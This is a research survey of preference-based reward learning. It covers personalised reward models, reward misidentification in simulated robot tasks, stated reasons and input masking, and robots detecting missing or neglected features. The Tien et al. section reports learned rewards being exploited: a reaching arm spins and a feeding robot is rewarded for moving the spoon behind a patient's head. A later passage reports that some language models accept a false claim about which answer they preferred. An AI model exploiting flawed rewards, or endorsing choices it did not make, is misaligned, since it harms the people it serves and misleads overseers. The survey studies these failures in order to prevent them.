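LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, which rules out many ways of mixing the features. Some remain, because any set of basic rewards works if everyone's reward is a weighted average of them. The rule also means that if one person likes long answers and another dislikes them, LoRe needs one feature for length and another for brevity. Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users who often disagreed. With a single feature, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe needed two features to match that version.

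Shenfeld and colleagues focus on stabilising training. Their results varied widely between runs, partly because the features could grow while the weights shrank, or the reverse. They start from a standard matrix factorisation of the raters' answers and penalise large weights. This controls the scale of the features, but rotating the features and weights together leaves the size of the weights unchanged, so the penalty doesn't determine the rotation.

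For each question to a new user, PReF selects the pair of responses whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain given the user's answers so far. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The selection rule follows the same idea as asking about the feature differences that past comparisons cover least, except that the features are now learned.

### Do real people differ in ways these models can learn?

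Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each compared 15 pairs of answers so that the system could learn their weights, then 15 more pairs in which one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers chose the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The features came from simulated users who preferred, for example, short or long answers, so features learned this way can be useful to real people. But no volunteer saw answers adapted to someone else's weights, so some of the advantage could come from changes that most people would like rather than from personalisation.

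Bose and colleagues reported much stronger evidence from PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with language models. For people absent from the training data, LoRe predicted 71% of choices and a shared reward predicted 61%. Eldagla and colleagues later found an error in the published code. It stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list, so a model could identify the rejected response by its added brackets and quotation marks. After they corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model it was built on. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the error had affected the published results.

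Eldagla and colleagues then ran a more direct test. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part, trained both, and measured how accuracy changed when they set the personal part to zero. They used PRISM and a sample of 200 people from Community Alignment, a larger data set of the same kind from five countries. The people in the sample had a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model, and removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Personal weights didn't help even for people with at least 250 comparisons, and they made predictions about 1 point worse for new users with only five answers.

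The method can find personal differences when they are large enough. For simulated people with known tastes, a person's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than someone else's. The method also recovered artificial preferences that Eldagla and colleagues added to the PRISM data. But they added these preferences to the numbers that a frozen reward model had produced for each response, so the test doesn't show that those numbers capture what real people disagree about. The frozen model had learned a single reward, and Barreto and colleagues had found that features learned this way adapt poorly.

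*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) avoided that limitation by training the whole network. Its own method, VRF, represents a person by a probability distribution instead of a single set of weights. A person who has given few or inconsistent answers gets a wider distribution, so the system makes less confident predictions about them. The table shows accuracy for people not in the training data. TL;DR contains human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, and PersonalLLM contains simulated people with very different tastes.

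| Method | TL;DR (real people) | PRISM (real people) | PersonalLLM (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 60.4% | 60.2% | 90.5% |
| LoRe | 61.0% | 59.7% | 88.6% |
| VRF | 62.4% | 61.6% | 95.1% |

VRF beat the shared reward by 4.6 points for simulated people, but by only 2.0 and 1.4 points on the two sets of real people. LoRe was within a point of the shared reward on both. VRF's advantage on PRISM also depended on how it handled uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues replaced its training loss with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, its accuracy for new people fell to 58.1%, below that of the shared reward. VRF more clearly improved the predicted probabilities, which on PRISM differed from the observed frequencies by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for the shared reward.

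The small gains could mean that people's lasting tastes differ little in these data, that the models haven't found the right features, or that each person gave too few answers. PRISM has fewer than six conversations per person on average. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement from random variation. If 60% of answers favour response A, 60% of people may always prefer A, or everyone may pick A 60% of the time.

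Asking the same people the same question twice separates these cases. In the first, each person's two answers always match, and in the second they match 52% of the time. A reward with weights fitted to each person could predict every answer in the first case, but no reward could predict more than 60% of the answers in the second.

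## Can stated reasons stop a reward from using the wrong feature?

A learned reward can predict nearly every new comparison correctly and still train a robot to do the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) documented this in three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, an arm feeding a patient with a spoon, and an arm scratching an itch. If people also say why they prefer one trajectory to another, the system gets some evidence about which feature to use. Reasons have made learned rewards more reliable in simulation, but most of those reasons came from the true reward, and real people's reasons are less dependable.

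### Accurate predictions, failed tasks

Tien and colleagues started with an expert robot trained on the true reward and replaced some or all of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 trajectories, ranging from skilled to aimless. They compared every pair, using the true reward to label all 52,326 comparisons without error. They then trained a neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward, and used reinforcement learning to train a new robot to maximise it.

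| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success of the new robot | Success of the expert | Learned reward's score for the new robot and the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The learned reward scored the new robot above the expert in every task, so the robots failed because the reward was wrong, not because reinforcement learning optimized it poorly. More data helped with feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but hardly helped with itch scratching.

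The feeding robot's true reward penalises the absolute distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the network learned something close to a signed distance. Let *d* be the spoon's position in metres relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it, ignoring the other two directions. The true distance term is −|*d*|, which equals *d* when the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in almost all of the training data. With the spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, the true and learned terms are both −0.2. With the spoon 20 centimetres behind it, the true term is still −0.2 but the learned one is +0.2, so the robot could raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

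The reaching arm learned to spin. In the training data, its joints moved slightly faster in states with a high reward, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The bonus made little difference to ordinary movements, but it became very large when the arm spun because the arm was moving so fast.

Joint speed has no effect on the true reward for reaching, which depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the effort the arm uses. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, the arm performed far better. The more of these inputs they left in, the worse it did. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its learned reward misused a relevant one, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

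Itch scratching was even harder. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network didn't learn this combination when the researchers added data, enlarged the network or removed irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply when they added one hand-written feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

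### Why high accuracy hid the fault

Tien and colleagues tested each reward on comparisons of 60 new trajectories, made in the same way as the training ones. The spoon was mostly in front of the face in these too, so signed and absolute distance predicted the same answers. Reinforcement learning then optimised the robot's behaviour for the learned reward, which took the robot into states that neither the training nor the test data covered.

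The researchers also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one. On the training states, a larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller network's (0.21 against 0.23). On the states that the trained robots visited, the larger network's reward was further away (0.71 against 0.60). Similarly, when the simulated answers contained random errors, test accuracy stayed the same or rose, but the robots did much worse.

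Tien and colleagues tried two natural repairs, and both failed. When they added a penalty for leaving the training states, the robot found ways to exploit the penalty as well. In what they describe as a preliminary test, they also collected new comparisons from the robot's own behaviour over 50 rounds, but the reward remained wrong. In a task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, however, the larger data sets gave a reward that was more or less right.

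Better-chosen comparisons can sometimes remove a spurious feature without any reasons. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested this in six small grid worlds in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one, an agent carries a glass of water past lava to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so a learned reward can favor calm water instead of reaching the goal. The proposed method picks the trajectory whose place in a ranking would give the most information about the reward and asks enough questions to place it. It then infers how that trajectory compares with every other one already ranked. In the lava task, the method's average return was 17.7, against 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. It had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but with only five runs per task, they call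 the statistical evidence "not particularly strong".

This approach needs a set of trajectories in which one feature sometimes occurs without the other. If calm water and arrival always coincide, no choice of pairs from the set can distinguish them, for the same reason that a million answers about one kind of pair could not distinguish closeness from tilt. The missing information then has to come from another source.

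### Asking which features are better

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people about the features behind a choice as well as the choice itself. In their example, a forager compares mushrooms by six features, such as colour, smell and weight. The forager says which mushroom is better, then which has the better colour, the better smell and so on, and finally describes which features mattered.

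The reward is a weighted sum of separate rewards for each feature. Training minimises

loss = (1 − β) × comparison loss + β × feature loss

The comparison loss is the usual Bradley-Terry error for the whole mushrooms. The feature loss applies the same formula to each feature's reward separately and adds up the errors. Peng and colleagues found that β = 0.5, which weights the two losses equally, worked best.

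The description allows a further step, called pragmatic because it relies on what people leave unsaid. If the forager mentions only colour, the system treats the other features as irrelevant to this choice. It then swaps their values between the two mushrooms in every combination and adds the new pairs to the data with the same answer. If the mushrooms differ in all five unmentioned features, this turns one labelled pair into 32.

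This helps with the coffee-carrying arm. Trip A always had one unit less closeness and one unit less tilt than trip B, so the owner's answers fixed only the sum of the two weights, −2. Suppose the owner, who picks A 88% of the time, adds "because it stays away from the laptop". The system then swaps the two trips' tilts to create a second pair in which A is still less close but now more tilted, on the assumption that the owner would still pick A 88% of the time. Only weights of −2 for closeness and 0 for tilt fit both pairs.

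Those weights are correct only if the owner doesn't mind tilt. Suppose the true weights are −1.5 and −0.5, and the owner mentioned only the larger concern. The owner would then pick A from the swapped pair 73% of the time instead of 88%, but the system never shows the owner that pair. It sets the weight of tilt to zero, so the robot can spill coffee without penalty. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values in the pair at hand, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

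In simulations, Peng and colleagues compared the full method with three others: comparisons alone, comparisons with feature questions, and comparisons with swaps. They measured how much probability each learned reward gave to the truly best option. The full method needed the fewest examples to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. It also beat ordinary comparisons in a flight-booking task, in which GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from real people's written descriptions.

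The researchers then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each of three kinds of question, and the full method again performed best. People using it reported no more frustration than people who gave only comparisons, and didn't take significantly longer. Because the groups were so small, this is weak evidence that the extra questions add no time or frustration. People who answered feature questions without writing descriptions did take longer, which is odd, since they had less to do. More importantly, Peng and colleagues gave every participant a reward function and taught them to calculate scores from it. Participants could get the right reasons from that function, so the study doesn't show that people can identify what drives their own preferences.

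### Making the reason explain the choice

The mushroom method needs a list of features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, which instead accepts a reason in ordinary words. In the paper's example, a robot should pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the trajectory that picks up the large one. A reward that is higher for red boxes fits these preferences perfectly, but it ranks a small red box above a large blue one.

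A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers **v**. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, turns the reason and the description of the task into lists **p** and **t** of the same length. The reward is **v** · **t**. ReCouPLe splits **v** into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

aligned part = ((**v** · **p**) / (**p** · **p**)) **p**

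remainder = **v** − aligned part

Multiplying each part by **t** divides the reward in two as well. Training then combines three penalties. The first is the Bradley-Terry error computed from the aligned reward alone, so that the stated reason has to explain the choice. The second is the squared difference between the two trajectories' remainder rewards, which stops the remainder from explaining the choice. The third applies when the aligned part exceeds a set share of the total reward, so that the network still learns aspects of the task outside the stated reason.

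For the boxes, suppose each list has only two numbers, with **p** = (1, 0) for "because the box is larger" and **t** = (1, 1) for the task. Suppose the network stores redness in the second number, so the large red box gives (0, 2) and the small blue box gives (0, 0).

| | Large red box | Small blue box | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 2 | 0 | 0.13 under ordinary training |
| Aligned reward | 0 | 0 | 0.69, because it predicts an even split |
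| Remainder reward | 2 | 0 | 4, the squared difference |

Ordinary training would keep this reward, because it already predicts the right choice 88% of the time. ReCouPLe pushes the difference between the boxes into the first number. Suppose the large red box becomes (2, 0) and the small blue box stays at (0, 0). The aligned rewards are then 2 and 0, the remainders are equal, and the first two penalties fall to 0.13 and 0.

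But this doesn't yet solve the problem, because the network learns **v** from scratch and none of the three penalties ties "larger" to size. The penalties would be exactly the same if the network computed the first number from redness. A second task with the same reason and the opposite colours can rule this out. If the large box is now blue, a first number based on redness gives the preferred blue box an aligned reward of 0 and the small red one 2. The predicted chance of the right choice is then 12%, and the error is 2.13. A first number based on size has an error of 0.13 in both tasks.

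Hwang and colleagues designed their experiments this way. A simulated arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, and the stated reason was always that the cube was larger. After training, the researchers swapped the colours and measured how often each reward still ranked trajectories correctly. The table averages their results over tasks. In the two-task experiments, the second task was placing for state input and pushing for camera images.

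| Method | State, two tasks | State, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, each task separately | 68.5% | 80.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Comparisons only, tasks together | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Reasons as an additional score | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

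Averages below 50% mean that the reward mostly followed colour. The third method adapts the feature questions of Peng and colleagues. It trains each trajectory's match with the reason to predict the choice, without separating an aligned part from a remainder. The looser version of ReCouPLe lets the remainders differ, as long as the aligned part differs more.

With two tasks, ReCouPLe was clearly better than the alternatives. With four tasks and the state as input, training on comparisons alone came within 1.5 points of it, so a greater variety of tasks provided most of the benefit that the reasons had provided. Reasons helped more when the input was images. Hwang and colleagues did not report results for ReCouPLe on a single task, although their red box example has only one.

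Dropping the penalty on the remainder lowered accuracy in the two-task state experiment from about 87% to 73%, so most of the benefit came from stopping the reward from explaining preferences in other ways. The method also does not need a reason for every comparison. Accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was 78% when a quarter of the pairs came with a reason and 82% when all of them did. Using sixteen wordings of the reason worked slightly better than using one.

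A second set of experiments used more varied reasons, such as "lifts puck cleanly". On a task not seen in training, ReCouPLe ranked 66% of pairs correctly and the looser version 63%, compared with 55% for comparisons alone. The reasons came from a program simulating a person. It calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the better trajectory, and usually named one of the components that favoured it most. It therefore sometimes gave a secondary reason, but always based its calculations on the exact true reward.

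### Letting a language model mark what matters

A person might prefer to give one instruction for the whole task instead of a reason for every choice. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to work out from the instruction which parts of the state matter. It learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons but addresses the same problem.

The robot hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the state. Given "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o should mark the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. Simply deleting the irrelevant numbers would make every mistake by the language model permanent. Masked IRL instead adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the reward:

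total loss = demonstration loss + λ × Σ |R(state with one irrelevant number disturbed) − R(state)|

If disturbing the person's position changes the reward from −2.0 to −1.7, the sum grows by 0.3. A reward that ignores the person adds nothing. Because this is only a penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark. The penalty doesn't depend on demonstrations, so a designer could also add it to the Bradley-Terry loss, though the experiments did not test this.

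Each simulated person could seek, avoid or ignore each of five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug, which gives 242 possible preferences. The main baseline, a network that received the same instructions but no marks showing which numbers were relevant, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to rank new trajectories equally well. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked well when the marks were perfect, but poorly when GPT-4o supplied them.

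With clear instructions, GPT-4o marked every number that mattered, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", almost half were irrelevant. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path and guess what the person meant. For example, if the arm detoured around the laptop, "Stay away" probably referred to the laptop. The guesses included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Using them reduced the share of wrongly marked numbers to about 30%, but left about 12% of the relevant numbers unmarked. The researchers trained the rewards on the most accurate of five rounds of guesses, so the results for vague instructions somewhat overstate how well the method works.

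Masked IRL was also tested on a physical arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts who moved the arm according to assigned preferences. Each reward was used to choose from a set of recorded trajectories, and the test measured how far the choice fell short of the best one. The average shortfall was 45% smaller than the baseline's with GPT-4o's marks and 59% smaller with perfect marks.

Marking relevant inputs helps with failures like the spinning arm, whose reward used joint speeds that it should have ignored. It would not have fixed the feeding robot, because signed and absolute distance use the same input, and a person would correctly mark that input as relevant in either case. A reason such as "because the spoon is closer to the mouth" also fails to distinguish the two distances if every example shows the spoon in front of the face. Correcting that reward requires either a feature that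 already measures absolute distance or an example with the spoon behind the head.

### Do people know their own reasons?

People can give useful verbal feedback to real robots. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), ten people taught a robot arm in front of a kitchen set, using either comparisons or statements about how a trajectory should change. They rated the resulting trajectories significantly higher when the reward was learned from statements, although they found comparisons more convenient. Their ratings don't show which features either reward relied on. People also need less self-knowledge to say what a robot should change than to explain a past choice.

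People's explanations of their choices can be wrong. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort of writing, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Across 750 comparisons, effort predicted the choices best and urgency had no overall effect, but participants afterwards ranked urgency as the most important factor. Weights based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, fewer than equal weights (58.9%) or weights based on their behaviour (61.3%).

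The gap is smaller than it sounds, because people ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. Urgency may also have had opposite effects on different emails, since people tended to want help with urgent routine emails but not with urgent unfamiliar ones. Someone who gives urgency as their reason could therefore be right about a particular email even if urgency has no effect on average.

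People may also invent a reason after the fact. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, so forgetting explains part of this. The result shows that people can justify a choice they never made, but it doesn't show that their explanations of real choices are false. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose.

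If someone's stated reasons leave out a feature that matters, methods that swap values or mark inputs train the reward to ignore it. If the reasons name too many features, spurious ones stay in. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found signs of the second error, as people whose choices depended on very few features still reported relatively more features as relevant. A wrong reason can also be worse than none. If the person with the toy box says "because it's red", ReCouPLe will attach the preference to redness, whereas a plain comparison leaves both explanations open. In preference training for language models, *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) found that irrelevant reasons hurt learning, and that general reasons helped more than detailed ones, which contain more irrelevant information.

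Even an honest reason may not name anything the system can measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people from the PRISM data set. After each conversation, people rated how much qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy had influenced their choice. These ratings had a standardised association of 0.55 with how helpful or factual people thought the chosen answer was, but at most 0.05 with measured properties of the text, such as length. Someone who says they chose an answer "because it was more informative" may be describing their impression accurately without mentioning that the answer's length helped create it.

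Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. But neither kind of statement improved prediction much. A model without personal information ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's reasons from their other conversations made no detectable difference, and adding their concrete feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. "Because the box is larger" is an unusually favourable reason, since a program can measure size and size fully determines the choice.

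Language models could supply reasons when people don't, but they can also justify choices they didn't make. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this false claim in 1.5% of cases when it had explained its original choice, and in 51.7% when it had given only the choice. Six models almost always detected the false claim in both conditions, so this weakness varies widely between models.

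A language model may also give the reason most people would have instead of the speaker's own. Suppose the coffee arm's owner says "Be careful on the desk" because of a handwritten notebook. A model that relies on common sense might mark the laptop as relevant and the notebook as irrelevant, and the masking loss would then train the reward to ignore the notebook. A demonstration that curves around both objects would not correct this mistake. The simulated tests of Masked IRL could not measure this risk, because every instruction came from a short list of features that the researchers chose.

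## What happens when a feature is missing or poorly taught?

The coffee arm could endanger the owner's notebook for two reasons. One is that the feature for distance from the notebook is missing. No choice of weights can then protect the notebook, and more data can only adjust the weights on other features. The other is that the feature is underspecified, meaning the robot has it but the owner's teaching never showed how much the notebook matters. In that case, a few well-chosen comparisons can determine its weight. The owner sees the same behaviour either way, so the robot needs some way to tell which problem it has.

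### Learning the wrong lesson from a push

Suppose the arm has features for tilt and for height above the table, but none for the laptop. The owner sees the cup heading over the laptop and pushes the arm aside. The push also lowers the arm a little, so the trip's height total falls by 1 while its tilt stays the same.

The robot treats the push as a comparison in which the owner prefers the corrected trip to the planned one. Suppose it starts by giving two explanations equal probability: a weight of −1 on height alone, or a weight of −1 on tilt alone. By the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who wants the arm low would prefer the corrected trip 73% of the time, and someone who cares only about tilt would prefer it 50% of the time. One push therefore raises the probability of the height explanation from 50% to 59%. Five pushes raise it to 87%, and ten to 98%.

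Both explanations are wrong, but the calculation only compares them with each other, so the probability of the less bad one can approach 1. The arm now carries the cup low, which does not protect the laptop. If the owner pushes the arm aside and lowers it again, the robot assigns even more probability to the wrong weight.

### Measuring how well any reward fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot also estimate whether any of its explanations is good. They added a number β, called situational confidence, to the usual model of demonstrations:

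P(trajectory | w, β) = exp(β w · Φ(trajectory)) / Σ exp(β w · Φ(any possible trajectory))

When β is 0, every trajectory is equally likely whatever the weights, and as β grows large, the person almost always demonstrates the best trajectory. The weights w must have length 1, because otherwise doubling them and halving β would give the same probabilities.

For example, suppose there are three possible trips, and some set of weights gives them rewards of 0, −1 and −2. If β is 0, each trip has a probability of 33%. If β is 3, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. Seeing a person demonstrate the best trip therefore makes a β of 3 almost three times as credible as a β of 0, while seeing them demonstrate the middle trip makes a β of 0 seven times as credible as a β of 3.

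The robot updates its belief about the weights and β together:

new belief(w, β) ∝ P(demonstration | w, β) × old belief(w, β)

If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights, no reward built from the robot's features explains the demonstration well. The robot can then stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the input and carry on. Bobu and colleagues later had the robot ask for feature traces for the missing feature.

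The 2020 study made the calculation feasible by using 1,500 sample trajectories, 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided a physical robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, height above the table and closeness to the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
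|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for every set of weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some demonstrations, high β for weights that avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

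The third row shows how the method can fail to detect a missing feature. From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The laptop feature explained those paths well, so they gave no sign that a feature was missing. Other demonstrators moved the cup directly past the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

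The fourth row shows the opposite problem. The table feature adds up height over the whole trip, so the best path drops to the table at once and stays close to it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a poor attempt even though the robot had the right feature.

### Detecting a bad explanation from one push

That calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond while someone is pushing it. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues compared the actual push *u* with *u\**, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

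estimated β = *k* / (2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u\**‖²))

Here *k* is the number of directions in which a push can act, such as seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose the owner pushes the arm mostly sideways, when a much smaller push straight down would have lowered it just as far. If λ is 1, the squared size of the owner's push is 10, and that of the smallest push that would have worked is 1, then the estimate is 7/18, or about 0.4. If the owner had pushed equally hard but almost straight down, the smallest push would have had a squared size of 9, and the estimate would be 3.5.

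The robot converts this estimate into a probability that the push concerns a feature it has, and changes its weights less when that probability is low. The conversion requires examples of pushes whose intended correction is known, so the experimenters collected single pushes from 12 more people. Pushes meant to correct an absent feature also noticeably changed the values of known features, so a robot that learns from every push wrongly changes its weights on those known features.

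In the main test, another 12 people corrected either the height of a cup or its angle. Estimating β made no significant difference when the robot had the relevant feature. When the robot lacked it, estimating β brought its path significantly closer to the desired one, and people reported fewer unwanted changes. This was only because the robot avoided learning something else from the corrections, and it still did not learn what people wanted.

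### Why noise looks like a missing feature

A careless person and a missing feature both produce a low β. Suppose the robot has only a tilt feature, and the owner compares pairs of trips that differ by one unit of tilt. The owner picks the more level trip 60% of the time, which gives a β of about 0.4. This could happen because the owner answers carelessly and has a 60% chance of picking the more level trip in every pair.

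Another possibility is that the level trip also passes close to the laptop in half of the pairs. A careful owner might pick the level trip 88% of the time when it doesn't pass close to the laptop and 32% when it does, which also averages 60%. Sorting the pairs by distance from the laptop would reveal the pattern, but the robot would need the missing feature to sort them.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this confusion and add that a low β could also mean the model of how people choose is wrong. They recommend collecting more data, and more varied data, because some set of weights may fit each input separately, but eventually no single set will fit them all. The problem is worse for flexible rewards, because a neural network that takes the full state as input can fit almost anything one person does. A poor fit is therefore rarer and takes longer to appear.

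### Do small modelling errors stay small?

No model of people is perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model can give either a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one. For any data set of continuous actions, they could construct an imaginary person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the reward's parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. However, this person deviates from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which a real person is unlikely to do.

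Their more reassuring result is a bound:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/*c*) × average difference between real and assumed behaviour

The difference in behaviour is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant *c* measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the reward's parameters. If *c* is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves the bound. The bound assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once increasing a parameter has made an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. The assumption fails if the actions never vary two features separately, because some changes to the weights then have no effect on behaviour and *c* is 0.

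Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft on a pad. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer the pad's position from their play. As the researchers moved the system's assumptions from near-perfect play towards how people really played, its error gradually shrank.

Skalse and Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion about inverse reinforcement learning. They proved that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, a tiny disturbance in behaviour can sometimes reverse the inferred preferences. For example, if an owner's laptop weight is −0.01 and two trips differ by one unit of closeness, the owner picks the safer trip 50.25% of the time. With a weight of +0.01, the owner would pick it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can make a slight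 dislike look like a slight liking.

The two results differ partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, so weights of −0.01 and +0.01 count as almost the same. Skalse and Abate measure whether two rewards rank behaviour in the same way, so the same two weights count as opposites. Requiring every reward to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make both rewards large without changing which behaviour they favour.

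Limiting the possible rewards in other ways, as a feature set does, can prevent some failures of this kind. But Skalse and Abate point out that this helps only if the true reward is still among the possibilities. If the laptop feature is missing, the true reward has been excluded. The bound from Hong and colleagues could at best limit how far the owner's unexplained detours distort the weights on tilt and height. It can't supply a weight for the laptop.

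### Finding the feature that a teacher neglected

Even a robot with every relevant feature can receive poor teaching. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time, although they do care about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a study from May, describe this with a separate β for each feature:

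P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁ + β₂w₂Φ₂ + …)

Here β₁ is how consistently the person attends to feature 1. Only the product of β₁ and the weight w₁ affects the demonstrations, so they look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (its weight is 0) or cares but pays no attention to it (its β is 0).

The robot therefore uses the variance of each feature across demonstrations to find features the person may have neglected, and asks about them. If four demonstrations pass 10, 20, 35 and 50 centimetres from the laptop, the variance is about 306 square centimetres. To judge whether that is high, the researchers simulated people who attended to each possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when people did and did not attend to it. Suppose a variance of 306 is six times as common among simulated people who ignored the laptop as among those who attended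 to it. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now six to one that the person did not attend to the laptop.

Distance from an apple will also vary, but only because people don't care about it. The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and dropped the others. The robot then says which feature it is uncertain how to handle, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from them, it assumes that the new demonstrations are informative about that feature and the old ones about the rest.

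In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five more demonstrations. The researchers scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest. Asking about the features suspected of being neglected gave better results than asking about random ones for each of the four features. The advantage persisted when the demonstrations neglected two features, though its size depended on which two.

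### When variance misleads

High variance can mean that a person doesn't care about a feature, and the language model's filter only catches features that most people would ignore. For example, someone with a waterproof laptop might not care where the coffee goes. Merker and colleagues suggested first asking people whether the feature matters to them, but did not test this.

Ignoring a feature also doesn't always cause bad behaviour. When simulated people ignored height above the table, the learned reward performed well from the start, because attending to the other three features happened to produce low paths too. Asking about height therefore helped little. Low variance can also be misleading. If the laptop is always in a far corner during training, its distance barely changes whether or not people attend to it, so the test gives little evidence of whether they do.

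Twelve people also taught a physical arm. The robot either simply asked for more demonstrations, showed its current behaviour first, or named the neglected feature. It always named the right one, so the study tested whether the explanation helped, not whether the robot could identify the neglected feature. The score rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 after a simple request and by 0.016 after the robot showed its behaviour. These changes are small on a scale from 0 to 1.

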